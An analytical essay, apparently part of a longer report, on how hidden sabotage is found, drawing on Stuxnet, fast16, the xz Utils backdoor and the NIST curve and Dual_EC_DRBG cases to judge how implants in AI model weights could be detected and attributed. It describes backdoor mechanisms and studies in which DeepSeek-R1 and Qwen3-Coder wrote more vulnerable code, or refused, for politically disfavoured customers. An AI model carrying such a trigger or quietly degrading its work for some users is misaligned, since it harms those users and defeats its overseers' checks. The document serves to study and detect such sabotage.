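Nobody has publicly confirmed a state implant in an AI model, so the best evidence on how hidden sabotage is discovered comes from ordinary software. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, stayed hidden for about three years. fast16, which corrupted physics simulations, stayed hidden for more than twenty years. A backdoor in the compression tool xz Utils stayed hidden for about five weeks. No routine scan exposed any of the three.

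### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It attacked the Siemens equipment that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It recorded the plant's normal readings, then showed them to the operators while it changed the centrifuges' speeds. In NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, the security researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade describes operators who could hear the machines straining next door while their screens showed nothing wrong.

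Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that outsiders discovered Stuxnet only after it had spread to computers beyond Natanz and made them crash. The Belarusian firm VirusBlokAda detected it in June 2010, according to *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* by Antiy, a Chinese security company that also analysed the worm. At first, many analysts thought Stuxnet was a tool for stealing industrial designs.

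Researchers at the security firm Symantec spent months analysing Stuxnet and published a dossier, last revised in February 2011. Each copy of the worm recorded the computers it had passed through. By comparing 3,280 copies, the researchers traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. After a Dutch engineer answered their public appeal for help, they also worked out that the worm looked for motor drives running at between 807 and 1,210 cycles per second, speeds that few machines other than centrifuges need.

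In February 2013 Symantec announced that it had found an older version, Stuxnet 0.5, which Arthur (2013), in *Symantec discovers 2005 US computer virus attack on Iran nuclear plants*, called a "missing link". This version closed valves to build up pressure inside the centrifuges. Someone had submitted a copy to a public scanning service in November 2007, but nobody recognised it for more than five years. Symantec's researchers recognised it because they already understood the later version. This is retroactive detection much as the argument from time describes it, with one discovery leading to another in an archive. The operators registered internet domains for controlling the worm in 2005, the year in Arthur's headline. Zero Day dates its installation at Natanz to the autumn of 2007.

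Later in 2013 Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, published a fuller reconstruction of both attacks. He matched the grouping of centrifuges in the code to control screens visible in pictures from President Ahmadinejad's 2008 tour of Natanz. In 2010 Langner had suspected that the target was the nuclear power station at Bushehr. He already had the code, but he needed more analysis and evidence from outside the code to correct the guess.

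Analysts never learned from Stuxnet's code who had written it, and most of what the public knows about that comes from people who talked. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel were behind the operation, and in 2019 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had helped get the worm into the plant. Zero Day adds that the developers tested it in the United States in early 2006 and that President Bush authorised the operation after seeing the results. None of this history can be found in the code, and neither can the damage, which NPR puts at a fifth of the centrifuges Iran was using. If everyone involved had kept quiet, analysts would still know in detail how Stuxnet worked, but they could only infer who made it from the choice of victim.

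People are still working on the surviving copies. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026) reports that a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code, apparently made with AI from public decompiled files, has appeared on GitHub. WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) describes the code as "still being studied, still being debated".

### How researchers deciphered fast16

fast16 is a harder test of the argument from time, because no crash led anyone to it. It has two main parts. A carrier program spreads across a local network and installs a driver, a low-level component of Windows. The driver alters certain other programs as Windows reads them from disk, so that they produce wrong numbers while the files themselves stay unchanged. Because the carrier spreads, an engineer who repeated a calculation on another computer in the building would probably get the same wrong answer. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026),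 the first public analysis, gives compilation dates of 19 July 2005 for the driver and 30 August 2005 for the carrier.

Several clues had to come together before anyone understood it:

1. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from America's National Security Agency (NSA). One of them helped NSA operators check whether other hackers were already on a machine. It included a list of driver names with advice such as to pull back. The advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".
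2. In October 2017 somebody uploaded the carrier to VirusTotal, the archive of suspicious files. Zero Day suggests that this may have been one of the Shadow Brokers, but nobody has established who it was.
3. In 2019 Guerrero-Saade, who works for SentinelOne, found the file there.
4. The carrier contained a file path that a compiler had left behind for debugging. The path ended in "fast16.pdb", which connected the carrier to the driver and to the name on the NSA's list.
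5. In early 2026 his colleague Vitaly Kamluk worked out that the driver changed the results of calculations.

Accounts of the third step differ. According to NPR, Guerrero-Saade read the odd advice in the leak and went looking for the file. According to SentinelOne's report, researchers found the carrier while searching old malware for Lua, a small scripting language whose compiled files all begin with the same few bytes. The leak mattered in both accounts, because without it the carrier was an unremarkable old Windows program and Guerrero-Saade would have had much less reason to keep returning to it.

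Having the file was not enough to reveal the sabotage. Nearly a decade after the upload, only one of VirusTotal's scanning engines flagged the carrier, and with little confidence. According to the episode outline of Security Conversations' *Cracking the Fast16 sabotage malware mystery* (2026), Guerrero-Saade held the sample for seven years, and a team at the security firm Kaspersky missed the sabotage routine. Most analysts who looked at the driver took it for a rootkit, a program that hides other malware. That was a sensible guess, since rootkits also intercept files as Windows reads them, but it gave the analysts no reason to look for altered arithmetic.

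AI's part in the breakthrough is easy to overstate. Zero Day says that the two researchers turned to AI after years of failure. According to NPR, Kamluk was supposed to be testing AI tools on the file, but solved it himself first so he could judge their answers. That took about two weeks, and he then had the models check his work. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, which republishes SentinelOne's own account, puts it at three weeks. It also says that five leading models working alone, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, got no further than calling fast16 a rootkit. They did better as assistants, and two of them cut the job to eight to ten hours for a less experienced analyst.

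SentinelOne then turned the investigation into an eight-stage test for newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in all three of its runs. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of the six model families tested finished, both with real errors. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that fast16 was a harmless compatibility tool, then withdrew the idea after checking what the alterations did in sequence. People supervised the runs and supplied the published analyses at the sixth stage. The models had no internet access, but the answer had been public for months and could have been in their training data. Even so, within months models went from failing at the first step to completing a supervised investigation, which supports the premise that detectors improve, at least for code.

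### From altered numbers to a uranium bomb

The driver contains 101 rules, most of which look for a particular byte sequence in a program and replace part of it. Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk turned these rules into search patterns and used them to search a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest matches were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, which models water.

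Within days, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* had analyzed the function that falsifies simulation results. The function leaves values unchanged up to a threshold, reduces them linearly beyond it, and finally holds them at a fixed level. The settings included the number 19.0, in a unit Reversemode couldn't identify. Reversemode's best guess was that engineers would think some material was stronger than it was.

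In May 2026 Symantec's *Fast16*, produced with help from the Institute for Science and International Security, a group that studies nuclear weapons programmes, identified the unit as grams per cubic centimetre, a measure of density. The tampering starts only in simulations of high explosives where the density of the simulated material passes 30, which uranium can reach under the shock of an implosion. Uranium's ordinary density is about 19, which would explain Reversemode's number. Symantec confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified a similar program, AUTODYN, as another.

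The matches in PKPM and MOHID were probably accidental. Red Sky Alliance reports that in SentinelOne's later tests, the rules made a meaningful series of changes in LS-DYNA but only haphazard ones in the other two programs, where they often matched generic compiler-generated code. But Antiy, a Chinese company, had already treated all three as deliberate targets, including PKPM, which dominates its market in China. Antiy described a campaign against nuclear engineering, buildings and water management, and took the early matches as evidence of a plan to make structures fail.

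### What remains unknown about fast16

Nobody has established who made fast16. When NPR asked, the NSA and the CIA said they had nothing to offer, and the Israeli military did not reply. The line in the NSA's list of known drivers suggests that the agency knew of fast16, and perhaps that the agency or an ally had made it, but the list does not identify who made the drivers.

Iran is the most likely target. David Albright, who founded the institute that helped Symantec, told Zero Day that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium all point to Iran, though he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. No victim has come forward, but the rules suggest that the malware was used. They cover up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec thinks the victims may have gone back to the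 older version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then added support for it.

If so, the engineers noticed a problem but didn't recognise it as sabotage. It is also uncertain which way the sabotage misled them. Zero Day explains that false pressure readings would make a working design look like a failure. But in one of Symantec's tests, the tampering made the simulated material appear more compressed than it should have been. Symantec concludes that fast16 would probably have caused delay in either case.

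fast16 gives some support to both sides of the argument from time. Sceptics can point out that it took almost 21 years to decipher and that the decisive clue came from a theft. But there was no known public copy for the first twelve years. After one was uploaded in October 2017, deciphering it took eight and a half years, even though very few people were looking. The shorter figure is the fairer comparison for an open-weight model, which is available to every investigator from the day of release.

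The consequences for whoever made fast16 are less encouraging for deterrence. Guerrero-Saade told NPR that he contacted American and Israeli intelligence before publishing and met no objection. This is weak evidence, because he may not have reached the people responsible, but it is consistent with a state no longer caring about an operation after twenty years. Exposure can even help the saboteur. Zero Day argues that the discovery of Stuxnet made Iranian engineers suspect sabotage behind every glitch, and that news of fast16 will do the same.

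### xz Utils

xz Utils compresses files on most Linux systems, and for years a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute. Other accounts, which investigators suspect were fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help, and he eventually gave Jia Tan the power to publish releases. In February 2024, after more than two years of preparation, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor. Version 5.6.1 contained it too.

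Jia Tan hid the backdoor in two compressed files disguised as test data. An altered script unpacked them and added the backdoor to xz Utils when someone built the software on certain Linux systems. The script was in the release packages but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally review changes. Once installed, the backdoor replaced a function in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to servers remotely.

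Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was investigating why OpenSSH logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to a backdoor in xz Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the infected versions were in the development editions of several major Linux systems but on few working servers. Alex Stamos, a computer scientist, said the backdoor would have given its makers a master key to hundreds of millions of computers if it had gone undetected.

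The release files were public, so anyone could have made this discovery by comparing them with the repository. Nobody seems to have done so before Freund. If Jia Tan's code had run faster, Freund might have had no reason to look.

The backdoor contains a public key, and only someone with the matching private key can use it:

1. The attacker signs a command with the private key and sends it to the server as part of a login attempt.
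2. The backdoor checks the signature against the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the server runs the command. If not, the login continues as normal.

Anyone can copy the public key out of the file, but no one can feasibly calculate the private key from it. Researchers can read the backdoor's code and watch it work on their own machine by replacing the public key with one they made. They still can't use it to break into a server that runs the original version.

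Only the holder of a private key can exploit the xz Utils backdoor, which makes old copies less dangerous than they might be. In August 2025 the security firm Binarly found at least 35 images that still contained the backdoor on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software packages. Debian maintained some of these images, and its developers declined to remove them because they were old development builds kept for historical purposes. Most backdoors that researchers have built into language models don't require a key. If an investigator published the trigger phrase for one of those, anybody could use it against everyone who still ran the model.

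Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the operation fitted a group linked to Russian intelligence, while the journalist Thomas Claburn thought it could be any state or a well-funded private group. The attackers lost their backdoor and more than two years of work, but no government has been held responsible.

### How code differs from weights

Compiled programs are also hard to read. Working out what they do from their machine instructions is called reverse engineering. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do this, using 19 specially written programs that average almost 17,000 lines and include protections against analysis. The task is difficult but well defined, because every machine instruction has a documented effect. An analyst may therefore know what a program does without knowing why. Reversemode, for example, could state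 exactly what fast16 did to a number without knowing what the number measured. A single weight has no documented effect of its own, because what it does depends on the input and on billions of other weights. Someone analyzing weights usually has to start by working out what the model does.

A known pattern is also easier to find in code than in weights. The 101 rules in fast16 led to LS-DYNA because the same bytes appear in every copy of a given version. Two models with the same implant could have entirely different weights if their developers trained them separately. Weights also lack most of the accidental labels that helped with fast16, such as the compilation dates and the leftover file path. The nearest equivalent is the training text a model has memorised, which Microsoft's scanner is designed to extract.

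Researchers could see what the xz Utils backdoor would do even though they couldn't trigger it on an infected server. In a model, the trigger and payload may both be unreadable, so an investigator who can't find the trigger may never see the payload. The signature check that protects the xz Utils backdoor is harder to build into a model, but the cryptographic backdoor by Draguns and others suggests that a capable developer could build something similar.

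The two quickest discoveries, of Stuxnet's later version and of the xz backdoor, began with side effects that a model would not produce. A language model does almost the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whatever the text contains. A backdoor learned in training adds no separate program that could slow a login or misuse memory, as the xz backdoor did, or crash a computer, as the later Stuxnet did. Any side effects would be in the model's output, such as unusual replies to prompts that resemble the trigger. Users see odd replies from clean models every day and seldom investigate them.

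fast16 is the closest match in this respect, because its victims also received plausible but wrong answers. They may have blamed their software, as Symantec suspects, or themselves. If a coding model occasionally wrote a flawed login page, its users would have just as many innocent explanations.

Investigators of xz Utils had clean versions from before Jia Tan's release, so Linux distributors could return to safe software within hours. For fast16, Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk needed a 21-year-old copy of LS-DYNA, which is no longer sold and took some effort to get. A model's base version is often easier to find, but it may contain the implant too.

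The number of people who use a piece of software is a poor guide to how many examine it. xz Utils was on a vast number of machines, but one volunteer maintained it and one engineer followed up the slow logins. Several security companies began studying Stuxnet as soon as it became news. Every VirusTotal subscriber with access to old files could get fast16, but for years hardly anyone worked on it. Some companies pay people to go through old malware, and Guerrero-Saade accepts the title "cyber-paleontologist" for this work, but searching retired AI models for sabotage is not yet an established profession.

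Each discovery also depended on luck. Stuxnet spread too far, the discovery of fast16 relied on a theft from an intelligence agency, and an engineer investigated a half-second delay caused by the xz Utils backdoor. With enough users and years, some accident of this kind becomes likely, even if each one is unlikely. Leaks matter most for weights because they can expose even an implant that no scanner will ever find. They add to the detection hazard in any year, even if detectors don't improve.

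### The sabotage nobody has found

These cases are known because somebody found them, which makes them a biased sample. Some of the bias comes from timing. To take invented figures, suppose that states have planted sabotage at a steady rate for twenty years and that each operation has a constant discovery hazard of 0.05 a year. The true average wait for discovery is then 20 years. But by the end of the period outsiders would have found only 37 percent of the operations, after an average wait of 5.6 years, because many of the slower discoveries would not have happened yet. The same distortion affects any list of past discoveries, and it makes hidden sabotage look easier to find than it is.

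The known cases may also be the ones whose developers were careless. Stuxnet's developers let a later version spread widely, and Jia Tan's backdoor slowed down logins. A worm that stayed inside Natanz, or a faster backdoor, might still be unknown today. Symantec notes that fast16 was built not to leave its target's network, and analysts have found only one version of it. If nobody had uploaded that copy, fast16 would still be just an unexplained name in the NSA's list.

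Archives correct some of this bias, but only for files that somebody submits. Unidentified sources uploaded two versions of Irongate, malware that imitated some of Stuxnet's methods, to VirusTotal in 2014. According to Fortune (2016), neither set off an alarm, and researchers at the security firm FireEye came across them only in late 2015. Siemens said that Irongate could not work against its operational systems, so it may have been an experiment. SentinelOne suspects that collections hold other important samples labeled "old but interesting". Public models don't depend on someone else submitting them, because their developers put them in the archive themselves.

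Public cases are also biased in the other direction. They understate how often somebody finds an implant, because some discoveries never become public. The NSA tool that mentioned fast16 was meant to help American operators recognise and avoid other countries' malware. The agency had evidently identified a good deal of foreign malware and chosen not to announce it.

These cases are too few and too selectively sampled to estimate the yearly chance of discovering an implant in a model. They do show that access alone doesn't guarantee discovery, since sabotage can sit in a public archive for years while experts examine and misread it. They also show that a careful state operation can become public two decades later through a leaked file name, so its planners could not have ruled out discovery by testing their code against every scanner available in 2005.

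## From a suspicious finding to proof of sabotage

Analysts know what fast16 did to a calculation, but not who built it. An investigator who finds a fault in a model has a harder task, because language models make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. To accuse a state of sabotage, the investigator has to establish four separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can the weights supply it? |
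|---|---|---|
| The model behaves oddly | Repeated runs of a verified copy, and the same tests on other models | Yes |
| The behaviour depends on a specific condition | Prompts that differ only in that condition, many repeats, and neutral conditions for comparison | Yes |
| Someone put it there on purpose | Training data, internal records or a witness, or a design that innocent training would almost never produce | Occasionally |
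| A particular state ordered it | Documents, intercepted messages or testimony that tie officials to the act | No |

Insecure code is not unusual in itself. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of four leading American models on 200 programming tasks. The models solved 83 to 95 percent of the tasks, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task was designed to expose. One faulty login page from a Chinese model is therefore no evidence of sabotage. The investigator needs to show that the model produces such flaws more often for some customers than for others.

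### DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike looked for such a difference in DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Its researchers tested the full model directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the answers. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), describes 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. One version told the model that it was writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

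The share of vulnerable programs rose from 19 percent when the system prompt named no customer to 27.2 percent when it named an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure, although none of these details was relevant to the tasks. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. Its reasoning, which users of the raw model can read, sometimes contained a detailed plan for the program just before the refusal.

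These numbers are good evidence of a conditional behaviour, with two reservations. First, each version of the system prompt produced only 250 programs, so the Tibet result amounts to about 68 vulnerable programs where the baseline predicts 48. With 120 versions compared with the baseline, around six would look significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance, and CrowdStrike mentions no correction for this. It is unlikely, though, that Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs would all stand out by chance. Second, another language model graded the code. It agreed with a human on 91 percent of a sample of 85 programs, but nobody reports whether it was equally accurate for every customer.

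CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one thing makes it behave badly in other areas. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to comply may associate certain groups with bad things and do worse work for them.

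The study appeared ten months after the model's release, but earlier results had reached the press in September 2025, after eight months. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reported that the share of flawed answers in those results rose from about 23 percent for standard requests to more than 42 percent in the worst case. CrowdStrike's method needed only tools that were already available in January 2025. Anyone with enough hardware could have run the same prompts in the first week, so this delay came from a lack of attention rather than immature detectors.

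### Qwen3-Coder

Alibaba's coding model Qwen3-Coder attracted suspicion sooner, in July 2025, the month it launched. Euro Security's *Alibaba Qwen3-Coder* (2025) warned of a possible "Trojan horse" without having tested the model. Evidence came only in May 2026, when the American defence consultancy Booz Allen compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent when the prompt said the code was for the US government. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose much less, one by 20 percent and the other by 5. Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

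The experiment partly repeats CrowdStrike's, including a task about PayPal payments and the use of a football fan club as a neutral customer. Its evidence is weaker than its headline number suggests. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 test runs, but the team could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If a model refuses different tasks for different customers, the programs left to compare come from different sets of tasks. The appendix also says that the Chinese models refused every task aimed at China and accepted every matching task aimed at Russia, but the main report's chart shows no model refusing more than 80 percent of the China-related tasks.

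A cleaner test came in October 2026 from Hirundo, a company that sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo repeatedly asked a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder for the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a private secret, and changed only the customer in the system prompt. The team collected 190 apps for an American defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral customers. It then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test of code security. The team counted an app as hackable only if an attack worked, so the result did not depend on an AI grader.

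Seventy percent of the apps for the American contractor were hackable, compared with 59 percent of those for the Chinese one, according to a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. That makes the American contractor's apps 19 percent more likely to be hackable. If both rates are out of 190 apps, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points. So the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and the result comes from a single task.

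Luria reports two more gaps. Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the American contractor's apps were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, with 70 apps for each customer. The three gaps don't all use the same measure and comparison, so they could have been chosen because they were the most striking.

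Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. Luria says this proves for the first time that the weakness is in the weights, but the result is less new than that, because CrowdStrike had already run DeepSeek-R1 without outside filters. It is more interesting as evidence that the gaps were a side effect of the political training. That evidence isn't conclusive, because any substantial retraining might have removed the gaps. Training a third copy for just as long on something unrelated would test this.

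Luria does not say whether Alibaba intended the gap, writing only "Whatever the cause". But he describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen findings as early evidence of backdoors, which goes beyond what either company claimed. Booz Allen states that the models generated no backdoors and that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Booz Allen's tests came about ten months after Qwen3-Coder's launch, and Hirundo's study came about fifteen months after it.

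### Innocent explanations

The case that DeepSeek's flawed code is a side effect of political training is fairly strong. Tom's Hardware reports that the model's code for the Islamic State had nearly twice the usual number of flaws. Many countries besides China oppose the Islamic State, and a secret plan to sabotage China's rivals wouldn't need to include it. But a model that generally does worse work for groups it has learned to treat as bad would also write worse code for the Islamic State.

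CrowdStrike also saw the pattern, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Comparing this model with the original Llama could help to settle the cause, because Meta made the original and an investigator would not have to worry that DeepSeek had altered both.

Kimi K2.5 doesn't fit this explanation well. It refused politically sensitive requests, often citing Chinese law, but its code for American agencies was no worse than usual. Political training evidently doesn't always make a model's code worse, and nobody has shown why it would in Qwen3-Coder but not in Kimi.

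Some of the differences could come from the prompts. In one example in *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote an exploitable image reader in every run when the surrounding code lacked a certain check, and a secure one in every run when a neighbouring file contained that check. The same paper warns that security-themed text may change a model's output even when it doesn't apply to the task, and a mention of a defence contractor is arguably such text. Given a request about air defence, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against helping with military work in its reasoning but still wrote the code, which was unusually buggy. Hirundo's comparison largely answers this objection because both of its prompts name defence contractors and so sound military, but Booz Allen's doesn't, because it compares a prompt that names a federal agency with one that names no customer.

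*SecDrift* (2026) shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. It tested whether naming an industry in the prompt changes the security of AI-written code. The prompts that named an industry had also dropped examples and altered some of the tasks, so a simple comparison could not isolate the effect of naming the industry. In the controlled version, the industry made no significant difference. CrowdStrike and Hirundo kept their tasks constant and still saw an effect, which counts mildly in favour of the political findings.

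Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba seems to have published a technical reply, but this is weak evidence of guilt because the companies may not want to discuss censorship. Either company could do a lot to settle the matter by running the same prompts on its private intermediate checkpoints. If the gap appeared during the training stage that taught the model political rules, the innocent explanation would be much stronger.

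The Qwen3-Coder result also doesn't fit well with a deliberate implant. Attacks worked on 59 percent of the apps for the Chinese contractor, so a state that had designed this would have left its own arms makers badly exposed to make American ones slightly worse off. But a saboteur who wanted deniability might choose such a small shift. The studies can't exclude this, because deliberate sabotage of that kind and an unintended bias would both produce a small shift.

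### How a late answer cleared the elliptic curves

Late inspection can also weaken the case against a suspect. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which now protect a large part of the internet's traffic. Each of the disputed curves has the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number. As far as anyone knows, almost every value of b is safe, but somebody who secretly knew of a weak class of curves could have steered b into it. NIST's procedure derived b by hashing a number called a seed, and the NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them. Hashing stops a designer from choosing b directly. It doesn't stop one from trying seed after seed until a weak curve turns up.

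When the NSA's Jerry Solinas, who had produced the seeds, was asked about them in 2014, he replied that he had hashed a humorous English sentence and could no longer remember it (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Solinas died in early 2023. That October, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the missing sentences, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

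Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that its model Claude traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not to sentences. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and got the published seeds. The seed of P-256, for example, is the 1,842nd candidate the generator produces from the clock reading for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

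This limits how much anyone could have cheated. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or 2^26. Valsorda allows for a free choice among the first 16 suitable candidates from each second, which gives 2^30 options, about a billion. The most serious attack that critics had proposed required choosing among 2^70 options, roughly a trillion times as many. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the rest. Valsorda's allowance of 16 candidates more than covers the skipped seeds, so the conclusion holds even without an explanation.

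A released model would be much harder to clear in this way. Its developer chooses trillions of words of training data, and no short calculation can set an upper limit on what those choices might hide. The nearest equivalent would be repeating the training run and getting the same weights, but few developers publish enough to allow that. A narrower suspicion is easier to dispel. An investigator with access to the training data might trace Qwen3-Coder's security gap to documents about political rules, much as Anthropic traced Claude's stray Russian replies to badly translated examples.

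The seeds also show that witnesses' memories can mislead an investigation. Solinas seems to have answered in good faith, but he misremembered, and people went looking for a sentence that never existed. The record in the standard was more reliable than his memory, even though he had made that record himself.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

People had reason to suspect the curves, because the NSA had also designed Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST adopted in 2006. Encryption software uses such generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG relies on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible.

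1. The generator holds a secret number s.
2. It bases its output on s × Q, and takes its next secret number from s × P.
3. Whoever chose the points could have arranged that P = d × Q, and kept d to themselves.
4. They can then multiply the point behind an output by d. Since d × (s × Q) = s × P, this gives them the next secret number and every later output.

The real generator leaves out a small part of each output, but an attacker can try all the possibilities.

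In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that the design allowed this, but they did not claim that the NSA knew d. *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor* later offered working code for the attack. Anyone demonstrating the attack has to replace the official points with a pair for which they know d, because outsiders cannot calculate d for the official pair.

Within about a year of the standard's adoption, researchers had proved mathematically that a backdoor was possible. The case then stalled until 2013, when documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had tried to weaken encryption standards. NIST reopened the generator to public comment and later withdrew it. Cook now states as fact that the NSA inserted a backdoor, and few cryptographers would disagree, although the secret number d has never become public.

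Both cases began with unexplained numbers from the same agency. Investigators found an innocent process that reproduces the numbers for the curves, but nobody has produced one for Dual_EC_DRBG. Its design also has a feature that an honest designer could easily have ruled out by generating the points in a way that others could check. Even so, most people were persuaded that the feature was intentional only by leaked documents.

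### What a late finding in weights could establish

Suppose that in 2035 someone finds a trigger in a 2025 checkpoint. How far this goes towards proving intent depends on how likely the same finding would be without it:

odds of intent after = odds before × P(finding, if planted) / P(finding, if innocent)

If the odds of sabotage start at 1 to 999, an invented figure, then a security gap that is three times as likely under sabotage as under ordinary political training raises the probability of sabotage to only 0.3 percent. A finding that is a million times as likely under sabotage raises it to 99.9 percent.

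The Qwen3-Coder result belongs near the low end. A finding at the high end might be a random twenty-character string that makes the model write login pages accepting one fixed password. Innocent training would almost never produce that. Some developers insert secret fingerprints in their models, but a fingerprint doesn't need to open a login page to work. A check for a cryptographic signature inside the weights would be similarly hard to explain innocently. The weights alone can therefore sometimes prove that somebody acted on purpose, if the saboteur built something precise. A vague statistical bias gives the saboteur less precision but is easier to deny.

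A matching hash would tie the implant to the developer's published file, but not to any particular culprit. The choice of target might suggest a motive, as it did with Stuxnet, but a rival could choose the same target to incriminate someone else. If models from two unrelated Chinese companies contained the same precise implant, a common author would be more likely, though both companies might also have trained on the same poisoned web pages. Investigators would still need a defector, a leak or a spy to show that a government gave the order.

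### What suspicion costs without proof

Suspicion alone already hurts developers, at least politically. Booz Allen admits that it has no proof of intent but still recommends that the United States block Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure. Its standard is that a model which "cannot be proven trustworthy" should stay out, which would exclude every model if taken literally.

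Within a week of the DeepSeek study, FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, went further than CrowdStrike and suggested that the model may produce malicious code intentionally. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists both sets of findings without relying on proof of intent, under the titles *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) and *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026).

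The commercial cost is harder to see. Luria writes that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, more than any other country's, and that 70 percent of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese model. Some of those downloads came before the findings, but there is no sign that downloads collapsed afterwards.

The evidence from the elliptic curves, which covers a longer period, is also mixed. Cook says doubts about the seeds held back adoption of the curves, and Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, says such doubt "chips away at trust". But Anthropic notes that most researchers already trusted the curves, and the curves became among the most widely used in the world. The NSA's innocence on this point also emerged too late to help much. Valsorda now recommends the curves over their main rival, just as newer methods designed to resist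 quantum computers are about to replace them.

Suspicion that harms innocent and guilty developers alike does little to deter sabotage. A government deciding whether to plant an implant cares about the extra harm that exposure would bring. If Washington is going to ban models from that government's country anyway, the prospect of a ban is no longer a reason to hold back. But proof might still drive away the foreign businesses that have kept using Chinese models despite the findings so far.
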